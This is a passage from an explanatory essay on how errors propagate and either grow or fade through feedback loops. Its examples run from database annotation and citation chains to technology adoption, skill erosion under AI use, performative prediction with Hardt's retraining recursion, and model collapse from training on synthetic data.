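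Copying could also change what a label appeared to mean. Pfam, a collection of protein families, used the name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for a structural part that many different enzymes share. Databases copied the name without its source, which made it look like the name of a single enzyme that performs both reactions. Schnoes and colleagues note that no enzyme in that superfamily does so.

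### Did the curators make the difference?

Swiss-Prot has a much lower error rate than the other databases, plausibly because its curators read the experiments and can stop a wrong label before anyone copies it. But Swiss-Prot also favours proteins that scientists have studied closely, which are easier to label correctly, so it would probably keep some of this advantage even if its curators worked less carefully. The three automatic databases share many identical entries, so their similar results are not three independent confirmations.

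Comparing labels within one database avoids part of this problem. In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) examined labels that curators had assigned using the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. They added errors at known rates, measured how these affected predictions from similar sequences, and used the results to estimate how many errors were already there. They estimated an error rate of 49% for labels based on sequence similarity and 13% to 18% for the others.

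People had curated both groups, so human curation alone was clearly not enough. The sources the curators consulted seem to have mattered more. This comparison also has a weakness, because curators are more likely to rely on similarity when no one has done an experiment, and those proteins may be harder to label by any method. Together, the two studies make it likely that returning to the evidence reduced errors, but they don't show by how much. A better test would give the same random set of proteins to curators and to software.

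*Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* (2021) reports laboratory tests of 122 proteins from a single class of enzymes. Many did not perform the reaction on their label, and the paper estimates from sequence comparisons that at least 78% of the class might be mislabelled. The class was poorly studied, so the figure is weak evidence about databases as a whole. *Amid genomic data explosion, scientists find proliferating errors* (2019), a Washington State University news report, describes a different kind of mistake. Researchers there found wrongly marked genes for every protein they examined, which left sequences cut short or missing.

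Automatic labels can also improve. Those in UniProt's Gene Ontology data became more reliable across successive releases, judging by whether later experiments confirmed them or curators removed them. They were about as good as the labels curators had inferred without experiments. Automatic labelling therefore doesn't have to make a database steadily worse, as long as new experiments keep arriving and curators can replace old labels.

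### How citations made a weak claim look strong

Claims spread through scientific papers by citation, and readers rarely look up the references. In *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein best known from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein then injures the muscles. Greenberg found 242 papers and 675 citations on this claim, and he counted 220,553 chains of citations that supported it.

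Very few of those paths began with separate evidence. Of ten early papers with original data, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to the group. Greenberg called this citation bias. He used "amplification" to describe how reviews and other papers without original data cited the claim and were then cited for it. Each of these papers could add thousands of paths without adding any data. Some authors also cited hypotheses as if they were facts, which Greenberg counted as a form of invention. He found the same distortions in grant applications, where they helped justify requests to fund more research on the idea.

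Greenberg studied a single claim in his own field, so his numbers do not show how common the problem is. Others have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* looks at 51 studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Those studies cited one another heavily, while a paper that questioned whether the operation worked got two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) covers much larger networks, with 764 documents on irrigation's share of the world's food and 2,926 on its share of the world's water use. The researchers counted the citation chains that ended at a document that gave no source for the number or did not contain it.

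### Wikipedia and the Brazilian aardvark

A false claim on Wikipedia can gain a source when a newspaper copies it and Wikipedia then cites the newspaper. In 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark, a nickname he had made up. British newspapers repeated the name, and a Wikipedia editor later cited one of their articles as the source for it. By the time Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker* in 2014, the name had also appeared in a book from a university press. An editor who checked the reference would have found a real newspaper article that used the name.

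The biologists, the medical authors and the journalists all copied a claim without checking the original evidence, then lost track of where it came from, so repetition looked like confirmation. Twelve matching database entries, a long list of references, or agreement between a newspaper and an encyclopedia would normally be a good reason to believe something, but here each could have come from a single mistake.

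When a claim's origin is recorded with it, readers can count the experiments that support it instead of the copies. Schnoes and colleagues recommended evidence codes, which are short standard tags that record how someone arrived at a label. The Gene Ontology has a code for direct laboratory tests, so a program can select only those labels. *Micropublications* proposes something similar for scientific papers, with citations that point to a particular claim and its data instead of a whole article. Neither method corrects errors in the experiments themselves.

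## How does adoption change when a product learns from its users?

How far a mistake spreads depends partly on how many people use the product that contains it. The usual account of how products gain users comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) drew on studies of farmers adopting new seeds and methods. Rogers sorted people by how early they adopt: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), the early majority and the late majority (34% each), and laggards (16%). Innovators in the farm studies tended to have larger farms, more money and more education than their neighbours, and they worried less about risk. The other farmers could wait to see how the innovators fared.

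### Adoption of a product that stays the same

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass put this pattern into an equation. If F is the share of eventual buyers who already own a product, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The last term, 1 − F, is the share of eventual buyers who have yet to buy. Some buy on their own initiative or because of advertising, at the rate p. Others copy people who already own the product, at the rate qF, which rises as ownership spreads. Across many products, p averaged about 0.03 a year and q about 0.38. With these values, copying overtakes independent buying once 8% of eventual buyers own the product. About 4% own it after one year, sales peak after about six years, and about 81% own it after ten.

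Bass treated p and q as constants, so an owner influences a neighbour as much in the eighth year as in the first. This is reasonable for a refrigerator, which works the same way throughout.

Some products become more useful as more people have them, which economists call a network effect. The economic history article *path dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, since a gauge is more useful to a railway when more of the lines it connects to use it.

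An early lead can then decide the outcome. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and people may drive on either side of the road. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog runs into the road, everyone else joins it. The drivers are then locked in, and none will switch sides for a small inducement, even though the side they all use may not be the better one.

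Arthur's mathematical version has two technologies, A and B. Half of buyers prefer A and half prefer B, they arrive in random order, and each earlier adopter makes a technology more attractive. Suppose a buyer's own preference is worth 10 points and each earlier adopter adds 1. Buyers follow their own preferences until one technology leads by 11, after which even those who prefer the other choose the leader. The lead moves like a running count of heads minus tails in coin flips, so this lock-in takes 121 buyers on average, and which technology wins depends on chance. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that buyers' expectations about what later buyers will choose can strengthen the lock-in.

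Arthur's technologies improve as more people adopt them, and he gives learning by using as one reason. But each buyer's copy keeps the design it had on the day of purchase. Someone who bought a steam car in 1904 was unaffected by design changes in 1905, whether they made the new model better or worse.

### Adoption of a product that keeps changing

Google Maps collects traffic data from its users, which improves its predictions and attracts more drivers, who supply more data. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright call this cycle data-enabled learning in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020), and describe three ways it differs from learning by doing. First, experience in building airframes made the next airframe cheaper, whereas data from users raise the amount people will pay. Second, a product can adapt to one person, as Google's Nest thermostat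 does when it learns the temperatures a household prefers. Third, a service that runs in the cloud can improve while customers are using it.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, a product is worth s + f(N) to a customer, where s is its value without any data, N measures the company's past business, and f is the value of what it has learned, up to some maximum. They assume that f never falls as N grows, so more data may not improve a product but cannot make it worse. This simplification is sensible for studying competition, but it rules out any error that grows with use.

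N includes customers who have left. A telephone network becomes less useful when subscribers leave, but a company with a learning product still has the data its former customers supplied, including any mistakes.

When a product learns from its users, the order in which people adopt it affects its quality as well as its sales. On Bass's average figures, a developer who retrained a product after one year would have data from only 4% of its eventual users. If these early users resembled Rogers's innovators, they would be richer and better educated than the people who adopted next. This skew can start what Pagan and colleagues call a sampling loop, if people the product serves badly leave before supplying the data that would improve it.

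Slow adoption of a product that doesn't change also works as an unplanned safety trial, because a few people discover its faults before most have bought it. An update to an established product skips this trial. If 80% of eventual users already have the product, all of them can receive the new version within days, unless the developer starts with a small group.

When users share one system, a single fault can affect them all at once. Google Maps shows all drivers much the same traffic information, so if it wrongly marked a road as closed, most of its users would avoid that road, leaving few phones there to show that traffic could get through. Google could correct the map for everyone at once, but only after someone noticed the mistake.

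When a product adapts to each user separately, its errors spread less but are harder to find. If a thermostat misjudges what one household wants, other households are unaffected, so they cannot recognise the fault from their own experience. Testers have a similar difficulty because users no longer share one product. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer might be acceptable on its own, while together they gradually make other explanations harder to consider. They argue that finding no fault in a sample of answers does not show that long use is safe. Their example concerns repeated use, not retraining, but retraining adds to the problem because test results apply only to the version tested.

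### Fewer reasons to learn

Adoption can also reduce the amount of independent human work, the stable signal that keeps many feedback loops from drifting. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix her own system, but she may also publish an explanation that helps others. If an AI system fixes the bug for her, she may have no explanation to publish.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. People in the model need general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and particular knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Their own effort produces some of each. AI supplies only particular knowledge, but people respond by making less effort, so they produce less general knowledge too. They ignore the harm to everyone else because each person's contribution is so small.

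General knowledge also goes out of date. Let X be its precision, which is high when uncertainty is low. In simplified notation, its precision in the next period follows from

1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + D

where E is the precision that people's effort adds and D is the uncertainty that comes from changes in the world. If X is 4, E is 1 and D is 0.05, then X stays at 4, because 1/5 + 0.05 = 1/4. If AI halves people's effort, X falls to about 3.7 in the next period and eventually to 2.9. In the full model it falls further still, because effort is worth less when general knowledge is poor. A doctor who does not understand a disease gains little from examining the patient more closely.

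How far general knowledge falls depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The critical value is an elasticity of 4, meaning that a 1% drop in the reward for effort reduces effort by 4%. If people respond less strongly than this, general knowledge settles at a positive level, which is lower when the AI is more accurate. If they respond more strongly, a society can end up in either of two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, depending on how much it starts with. In that case, once AI accuracy passes a certain level, only the state with no general knowledge remains.

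An elasticity of 4 is far higher than most estimates of how working hours respond to pay, although effort spent on learning may respond differently. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make effort less responsive. Complete collapse therefore looks unlikely in medicine, but general knowledge can still decline gradually at a lower elasticity.

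The model also makes the strong assumptions that particular knowledge is worthless without general knowledge and that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. The second is already false in mathematics, where AI systems produce new results and software can check proofs. In an extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI-generated data add to general knowledge, which then never falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it. Better sharing of what people learn raises general knowledge in every version that holds AI accuracy constant. The analysis is theoretical, so it shows how a collapse could happen but not how likely one is.

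Evidence supports one step in the argument, that people contribute less in public. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, activity there had fallen by about 25% relative to Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts. Readers' ratings of the posts did not change significantly, so the site does not seem to have lost only its weakest material. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a study of Wikipedia, which found that people read and wrote articles less in areas where ChatGPT was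 a good substitute.

Knowledge need not shrink when programmers post less on public sites, because they still fix their bugs and a chatbot's developer may learn from their conversations with it. But other programmers cannot read those conversations to dispute or correct a wrong answer, which might get a reply within the hour on a public site.

### Skill erosion and the way back

People also need skill to recognise a wrong answer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to look for growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before they started using AI, and in 22% of the examinations they later did without it. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may explain part of the fall.

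Two related mathematical models from late 2026 examine what could happen if such losses last. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which each person works either alone or with AI. Someone working alone earns an amount equal to their skill, which is 1 for an expert. Someone working with AI earns a benefit that is the same for everyone, minus a penalty that grows as more people use AI and their work becomes more alike. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and declines without it. People occasionally compare their earnings with someone else's and tend to copy whoever earns more.

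Over some range of AI's benefit, this population has two stable states. In one, few people use AI, and most are skilled and would gain nothing by switching to it. In the other, almost everyone uses AI, and most have lost their skill and would earn very little without it. If the benefit rises slowly, adoption stays low until the benefit reaches a threshold, then jumps. If the benefit later falls, adoption stays high until the benefit is well below that threshold, an effect called hysteresis.

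Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, focuses on how a population returns to unaided work after adopting AI. In the simplest version of this model, which has no penalty for similar work, someone must give up AI, earn almost nothing at first, and hold out long enough to regain a skill worth copying. The population returns only if the average skill of such people, over the time they hold out, exceeds the benefit of AI.

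| Version of the model | AI use takes off when its benefit rises above | People go back when its benefit falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Frigerio and colleagues, using average skill | 0.925 | 0.325 |
| Frigerio and colleagues, tracking each person's skill | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Lambiotte, people only copy others | 1 | 0.32 |
| Lambiotte, with 2% of decisions made at random | 0.82 | 0.48 |

The rows use different settings, so they don't directly compare the two models, but they show how much the result depends on modelling details. Tracking individuals shrinks the gap in Frigerio and colleagues' model because the people who still work alone keep practising. They are more skilled than the average person, so working alone continues to look attractive to them. The size of this effect depends on how quickly skills change compared with how often people switch.

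Lambiotte found that the speed of relearning determines how far the benefit must fall before people go back to low use. Doubling that speed raised the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, while the speed of forgetting had no effect on it. But the faster people lost their skills, the shorter the temporary advantage needed to keep them from going back. In one set of simulations, the benefit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, and then returned to 0.6. Every population went back to low use when the higher benefit lasted 15 units of time, but none did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is about four months.

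Customers of earlier technologies could leave when a product got worse, and hysteresis of this kind would weaken that check. In the third row of the table, a tool that was as good as an expert could lose two-thirds of its value before people abandoned it. But people in these models cannot switch to a different AI tool, and they copy others without considering what they would earn with their own skill. AI quality is also an outside input to the models, so the loss of human skill never makes the AI worse.

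Lambiotte builds on the earlier model, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. Neither paper fits its model to data on real users. Frigerio and colleagues cite randomised experiments suggesting that AI help with mathematics and reading can lower people's later performance without it, but caution that these experiments do not show a lasting loss. They also note that some forms of assistance help people learn, which could weaken or even reverse the effect.

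### Reasons to expect weaker effects

Lock-in may be less of a danger than the cycle of users and data suggests. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, argue that people confuse the advantage of having data with ordinary network effects, which are usually stronger. A company can match a rival's telephone network only by winning more subscribers, but a company short of data can buy some or write a better algorithm. Many products also learn most of what they can from relatively few customers. In speech recognition, public datasets and better methods had already removed much of the value of a company's own data.

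Customers' expectations also matter less. Someone choosing a games console thinks about which one their friends will buy, but few people choose a product by predicting which one will improve most from its users' data. A newcomer can therefore win customers with a better product today. In Hagiu and Wright's analysis, the company that can create the most value over time usually wins even if it starts with less data, because it is willing to charge less at first. They see a risk of inefficient lock-in mainly where switching is difficult and customers expect others to stay with the leader. A product that adapts to each user can make switching difficult, since anyone who leaves has to start again.

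The market for language models partly supports their view. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. ChatGPT's early popularity did not lock those businesses in. This is an imperfect test of data-enabled learning, though, because developers generally do not train on business customers' data without permission.

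Easy market entry protects customers less from errors, because companies that catch up by buying the same data or collecting the same web pages may pick up the same mistakes.

A broader objection is that society will adopt AI slowly enough to correct its faults. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most dangerous uses to spread especially slowly because of regulation and caution. If they are right, people will find many faults in minor uses before they depend on AI for major decisions.

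Surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming support part of this argument. By August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, about 55% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI. Personal computers had reached about 20% three years after the first mass-market model, and the internet about 30% after a similar period. Yet AI took up less than 6% of Americans' working hours, so far more people had tried it than relied on it heavily. Both the share of adults who have used AI and the share of working hours spent on it have probably risen since.

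Some feedback loops need only light use. A person who spends five minutes a day with a chatbot can still rate its answers or paste its text into a web page, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025. Loops that involve loans or medical treatment require organisations to let a model influence their decisions, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is much stronger there. Even in those organisations, slow adoption only delays the first use of a product. A company might take a year to approve the coding tool Cursor, but its programmers could then receive a new version of the model every five hours.

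## When does an error in a retraining loop shrink, and when does it grow?

A new version arrives every five hours, so an error has many chances to grow or fade. Which one happens depends on the loop gain, and a branch of theory that began in economics helps explain what determines that gain.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast an economy, because people react to a forecast and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in the 1950s that a forecaster can, in principle, find a prediction that comes true after everyone has reacted to it. But a forecaster who just keeps updating may never arrive at that prediction.

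### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied that question for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. They write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. In each round of retraining, developers find the settings with the lowest average error on D(θ), release the model with those settings and collect the data it produces. A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is tested on the data it would produce.

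Their example is a coin whose odds depend on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the true chance. A forecast of 70% then leads to 74% heads. The next model forecasts 74%, which leads to 74.8%, and the forecasts settle at 75%, where forecast and result agree. Each round shrinks the distance from 75% to a fifth of its previous size, from 5 points to 1 to 0.2, so the loop gain is 0.2.

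The optimal model forecasts about 83%, but the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further towards heads, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. "Optimal" means only that the error is low. A company might achieve a low error by making people more predictable, and Fybish and Susnjak describe a measure, "performative power", of how far a company can steer people in this way.

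A stable model can be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the model's influence is weak enough and the error rises steeply away from the best settings. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to a single model, which has the highest error of all possible models.

### Why the first proofs required weak influence

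Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem depends on a single number, which later papers call ρ:

ρ = L × B / C

L measures how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit. B measures how strongly a change in the data alters the direction in which training pushes the model. C measures how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ, so ρ is an upper limit on the loop gain. If ρ is below one, there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it.

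Sharp curvature (a large C) keeps successive models close together, while the movement of the data drives them apart. The proof works only when the effect of curvature is stronger. Perdomo and colleagues also showed by example that retraining may never settle if any one of the conditions fails. In one example, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts one half or more, and 1 if it predicts less. No stable model exists, and retraining produces the predictions 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. A navigation app could behave like this if drivers avoided every road it expected to be busy.

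Jumps of this kind are common. If a doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk is above 20%, two patients at 19.9% and 20.1% may have very different outcomes. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice". A better search method probably won't solve the problem in general either. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once ρ is even slightly above one, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which computer scientists doubt that any fast method exists.

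A low enough ρ guarantees convergence even in the worst case, but many loops are easier and may converge without that guarantee. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender with data on 18,357 people, who could alter three of their ten recorded features to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people could change those features only a little, and failed to settle when they could change them a lot. The researchers also tried a version that adjusted the model by one small step per round. None of their settings met the theorem's condition for this version, but it still settled when people could change their features only a little.

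Farina and Perdomo avoid the restriction by letting the developer choose at random among several models. In the example that jumps between 0 and 1, the developer could choose with equal probability between a model that predicts 0.50 and one that predicts 0.49. Half of the outcomes would then be 0 and half would be 1, and no single model would do noticeably better on the combined data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) had already studied such mixtures, but its method needed far more releases to reach high precision. With the newer method, the number of releases needed is roughly proportional to the number of settings in the model. This is practical for a credit score with a few dozen settings, but not for a language model with billions. The proof also assumes that the error measure has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck, and this assumption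 doesn't hold for large neural networks.

### Hardt's recursion

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, starts from what the model does not influence. His example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video. It gives videos with high predictions a more prominent place, which itself makes people watch them for longer. Let M be the current model's prediction for a video and S the stable signal, in this case the video's quality. Hardt assumes that the average watch time is

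αS + βM

Here α is the strength of the stable signal, and β is the feedback strength, the share of each prediction that is added to the outcome. If β is 0.9, raising a prediction by ten minutes adds nine minutes to watch time.

The developer then retrains, with a penalty on large predictions. Such a penalty is a form of regularization, which developers normally use to stop a model from fitting accidents in its data. For each video, training looks for the prediction a that minimises the average of

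(a − watch time)² + δa²

where δ sets the size of the penalty. The minimum is where the slope is zero, at a = (average watch time)/(1 + δ). Putting in the formula for average watch time gives the next model:

M(next) = (αS + βM) / (1 + δ)

The model stops changing when M(next) equals M, which happens at the fixed point

M* = αS / (1 + δ − β)

Subtracting the fixed point from both sides of the recursion shows what happens to an error:

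M(next) − M* = [β / (1 + δ)] × (M − M*)

The loop gain is therefore β/(1 + δ). The error shrinks if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. β is negative when predictions defeat themselves, as when drivers crowd onto a road because an app predicted it would be clear. The error then changes sign every round.

With α = 0.1, β = 0.9 and δ = 0, nine-tenths of the outcome comes from the model. Suppose people would watch a video for 10 minutes based on its quality alone, but the first model predicts 20. The average watch time is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 minutes, so the next model predicts 19, and the one after that predicts 18.1. The error falls from 10 minutes to 9 to 8.1, and it halves about every 6.6 rounds, since 0.9^6.6 is about one half. Halving takes about 33 hours if each round lasts five hours, and more than six years if each lasts a year.

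If β is 1.1 instead, an error grows by 10% each round and doubles in a little over seven rounds. A penalty of δ = 0.2 lowers the gain to 1.1/1.2, or about 0.92, so the error shrinks, halving about every eight rounds.

In both cases the mistake happens once, but some mistakes recur every round, for example because a rating form always favours long videos. Suppose the form adds one point of bias per round, with β at 0.9 and δ at 0. The total bias is 1 point after the first round, 1.9 after the second and 2.7 after the third. It settles at 10, where the loop removes one point per round, as much as the form adds. In general, a bias of b added per round settles at b/(1 − gain) if the gain is between zero and one.

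| Loop gain | What is left of a single error after ten rounds | Where a bias of one point per round ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 2 points |
| 0.9 | 35% | 10 points |
| 0.99 | 90% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | Rises by one point every round |
| 1.1 | 259% | Rises faster every round |

A gain below one therefore eventually removes an old mistake, but it only limits a mistake that keeps recurring. The final bias from a recurring mistake grows quickly as the gain approaches one, and is ten times as large at a gain of 0.99 as at 0.9.

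### The price of regularization

A larger δ always lowers the gain, but it also shrinks the predictions. With α = 0.1, β = 1.1 and δ = 0.2, the fixed point happens to equal S, so the model ends up predicting 10 minutes for the 10-minute video. Hardt notes that δ = 2β always ensures convergence when β is positive. In this example, δ would be 2.2, and the model would end up predicting about 29 seconds for the same video. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can remove the meaningful stable points.

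Hardt answers that the developer can work backwards from the shrunken predictions. In the first example, the predictions were 20, 19 and 18.1. The first change was −1 and the second −0.9, so β is 0.9. The part of the second prediction that did not come from the first is 19 − 0.9 × 20 = 1, which is αS. Dividing αS by 1 − β gives 10, so two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate where the loop would end. This works only if β and the stable signal stay the same from one round to the next, because otherwise the ratio between successive changes does not give β.

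### Why a ranking can survive when the numbers do not

A platform that just has to decide which video to put first needs only the order of the predictions, not their size. For such cases, Hardt studies a second method, called normalization, in which the developer rescales all the predictions together after each round to keep their overall size the same.

Suppose two videos have qualities of 8 and 6, but the first model scores them 6 and 8. Let α be 0.1 and β be 1.1, with no regularization. Without rescaling, the scores become 7.4 and 9.4 after one round and 8.9 and 10.9 after two. The worse video stays two points ahead indefinitely, because each round the feedback adds 0.2 to its lead and the signal subtracts 0.2. If the first model had put the worse video more than two points ahead, the lead would have grown.

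With rescaling, the scores after one round are about 6.2 and 7.9. By the ninth round they are 7.2 and 7.0, so the better video is ahead, and they then approach 8 and 6. The signal contributes the same amount in every round, while rescaling keeps cutting the model's own contribution back to its original size.

Hardt proves that this works for any positive β, however large, unless the first model is the exact opposite of the signal. He measures the remaining error as the angle φ between the model's pattern of scores and the signal's. Each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most β/(α + β), which is always below one. But when β is a hundred times α, that limit is about 0.99, and convergence can take hundreds of rounds.

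The developer recovers the relative scores and therefore the ranking. The developer cannot tell from the scores of 8 and 6 how many minutes people will watch, because the rescaling fixed their overall size in advance. In Hardt's illustration, a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, and repeated retraining still ends up ranking items by quality.

### What these results assume

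Hardt's result requires a stable signal. If α is zero and β is one, the model reproduces itself and keeps whatever errors it started with. Encouragingly, even a weak signal is enough. Hardt extends the result to language models trained on mixtures of real and synthetic text. Lee and Zrnic (2026) reach a related conclusion from Perdomo and colleagues' theorem in *Partially Performative Prediction*. If a share w of the data does not depend on the model, the limit on the gain falls from ρ to (1 − w)ρ. When ρ is 1.2, a share of 25% lowers the limit to 0.9.

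The independent data must also stay the same between rounds of retraining. Lee and Zrnic simulated credit scoring with records from 30,000 people and added a group who did not react to the model. Increasing this group's share kept the retrained model closer to the stable one if the group stayed the same, but made the results worse if the group changed at random every round, because each new model was fitted to a population that had since changed.

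A retraining loop can converge on a wrong answer, so convergence is no evidence that the model is right. Suppose that α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, and that the measure of quality overstates one kind of video by 10 points. The measure adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 point of bias each round, and the model's total bias settles at 10 points, the same as the bias in the measure.

Hardt's main results also assume unlimited data in each round. With real samples, every round adds some random error. These errors partly cancel, so at a gain of 0.9 the accumulated error typically settles at about 2.3 times the error from a single round, compared with ten times for a consistent bias. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for limited data needs ρ below one half instead of one, and the number of examples it requires rises steeply with the number of features. Hardt also examines a model that takes one small training step after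 each example. If the steps stay the same size, the model keeps moving around near the fixed point without reaching it.

The recursion applies even if the platform changes how often each kind of video appears, as long as every kind keeps appearing. The nurseries that sent no Tarrow pears to cold districts would not meet this condition.

Finally, a ranking is reliable only if feedback is equally strong for every item in it. Suppose α is 0.1 and δ is 0, and a video of quality 10 has a β of 0.5, while one of quality 8 has a β of 0.8 because the platform promotes it more heavily. Their fixed points are 0.1 × 10/0.5 = 2 and 0.1 × 8/0.2 = 4. Retraining converges for both videos, but the lower-quality video stays ranked above the better one.

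### A house-price model that learned from its own estimates

A simulation of house prices shows how hard it can be to detect any of this from inside the loop. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, used real data on homes in Boston. A model learned from 30% of the sales, then estimated the price of each further home as it came up for sale. With probability p, the buyer and seller trusted the estimate and agreed on a price near it. Otherwise the home kept its original price. Each new sale replaced the oldest one in the data, and the model was due for retraining after every 20 sales. Khritankov tested each version on a held-out quarter of the current data.

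The test scores rose each round toward an R² of 1, at which the model would explain all the variation in prices. They rose faster when more people trusted the estimates. When fewer than half did, the score might never reach 1 and could fall. A simple linear model scored lower than a more flexible one at first but overtook it after several rounds.

The model's test score rose because its test data increasingly consisted of prices that earlier versions had suggested, not because it had learned anything new about houses. In Hardt's terms, β is roughly p and α is 1 − p. If 70% of buyers follow the estimate, an error should halve with about every two complete replacements of the data, which take longer here because each round replaced only 20 sales. The recursion therefore suggests that the estimates would drift back towards the original prices. The test score could not confirm this, because it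 would also rise if every buyer followed the estimate, in which case α would be zero and nothing would tie prices to what people would otherwise have paid.

*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) gives conditions under which the gaps between predictions and recorded outcomes shrink to zero, and others under which they grow without limit. When the gaps shrink, the model and its data agree more and more closely, whether or not either matches what the outcomes would have been without the model. Khritankov suggests running a simple model alongside the main one to check for a feedback loop. If the simple model's accuracy keeps improving by itself, which it should not, the system may be learning from its own output.

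A rising score can also strengthen the loop. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) analyses a mathematical model in which the feedback makes a pricing algorithm's estimate of its own error too low, and home sellers then rely on the algorithm too much. Sale prices can end up unrelated to what buyers would have wanted without it. If trust grows in this way, β rises from round to round, and a loop gain measured as safe in the first year could be unsafe by the third.

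## What happens when models train on their own outputs?

The house-price model learned from real sales, but a developer can also train a model only on an earlier model's text or images. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance when successive generations of models train on more and more synthetic data. The models lose rare cases and variety first, then general accuracy. Random sampling is enough to cause this, even if nobody adds a false statement.

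### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose a model's only task is to generate realistic adult heights for a town. Heights there follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 10 cm. The variance is the square of that, 100. A developer measures 100 residents, fits a bell curve to their heights, and uses it to generate 100 synthetic heights. The next model is a bell curve fitted only to those synthetic heights, and each later model is fitted only to 100 heights generated by the one before it.

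The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the settings that make the observed data most probable. For the variance, this means averaging the squared distances from the sample's own average. That average lies closer to the sample than the true one does, since it comes from the same 100 numbers, so the variance tends to come out slightly too low. With n samples,

expected V(next) = (1 − 1/n) × V

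With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% each round. After 100 rounds it is about 37% of its original value (0.99^100), and the standard deviation has shrunk from 10 cm to about 6 cm.

The median run does worse than this, ending at about 13%, because a few runs with a large variance pull up the average. The standard statistical correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100, removes the 1% loss on average. But the median run still falls to about 36% after 100 rounds, because random rises and falls do not cancel when they multiply. For example, a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the original value.

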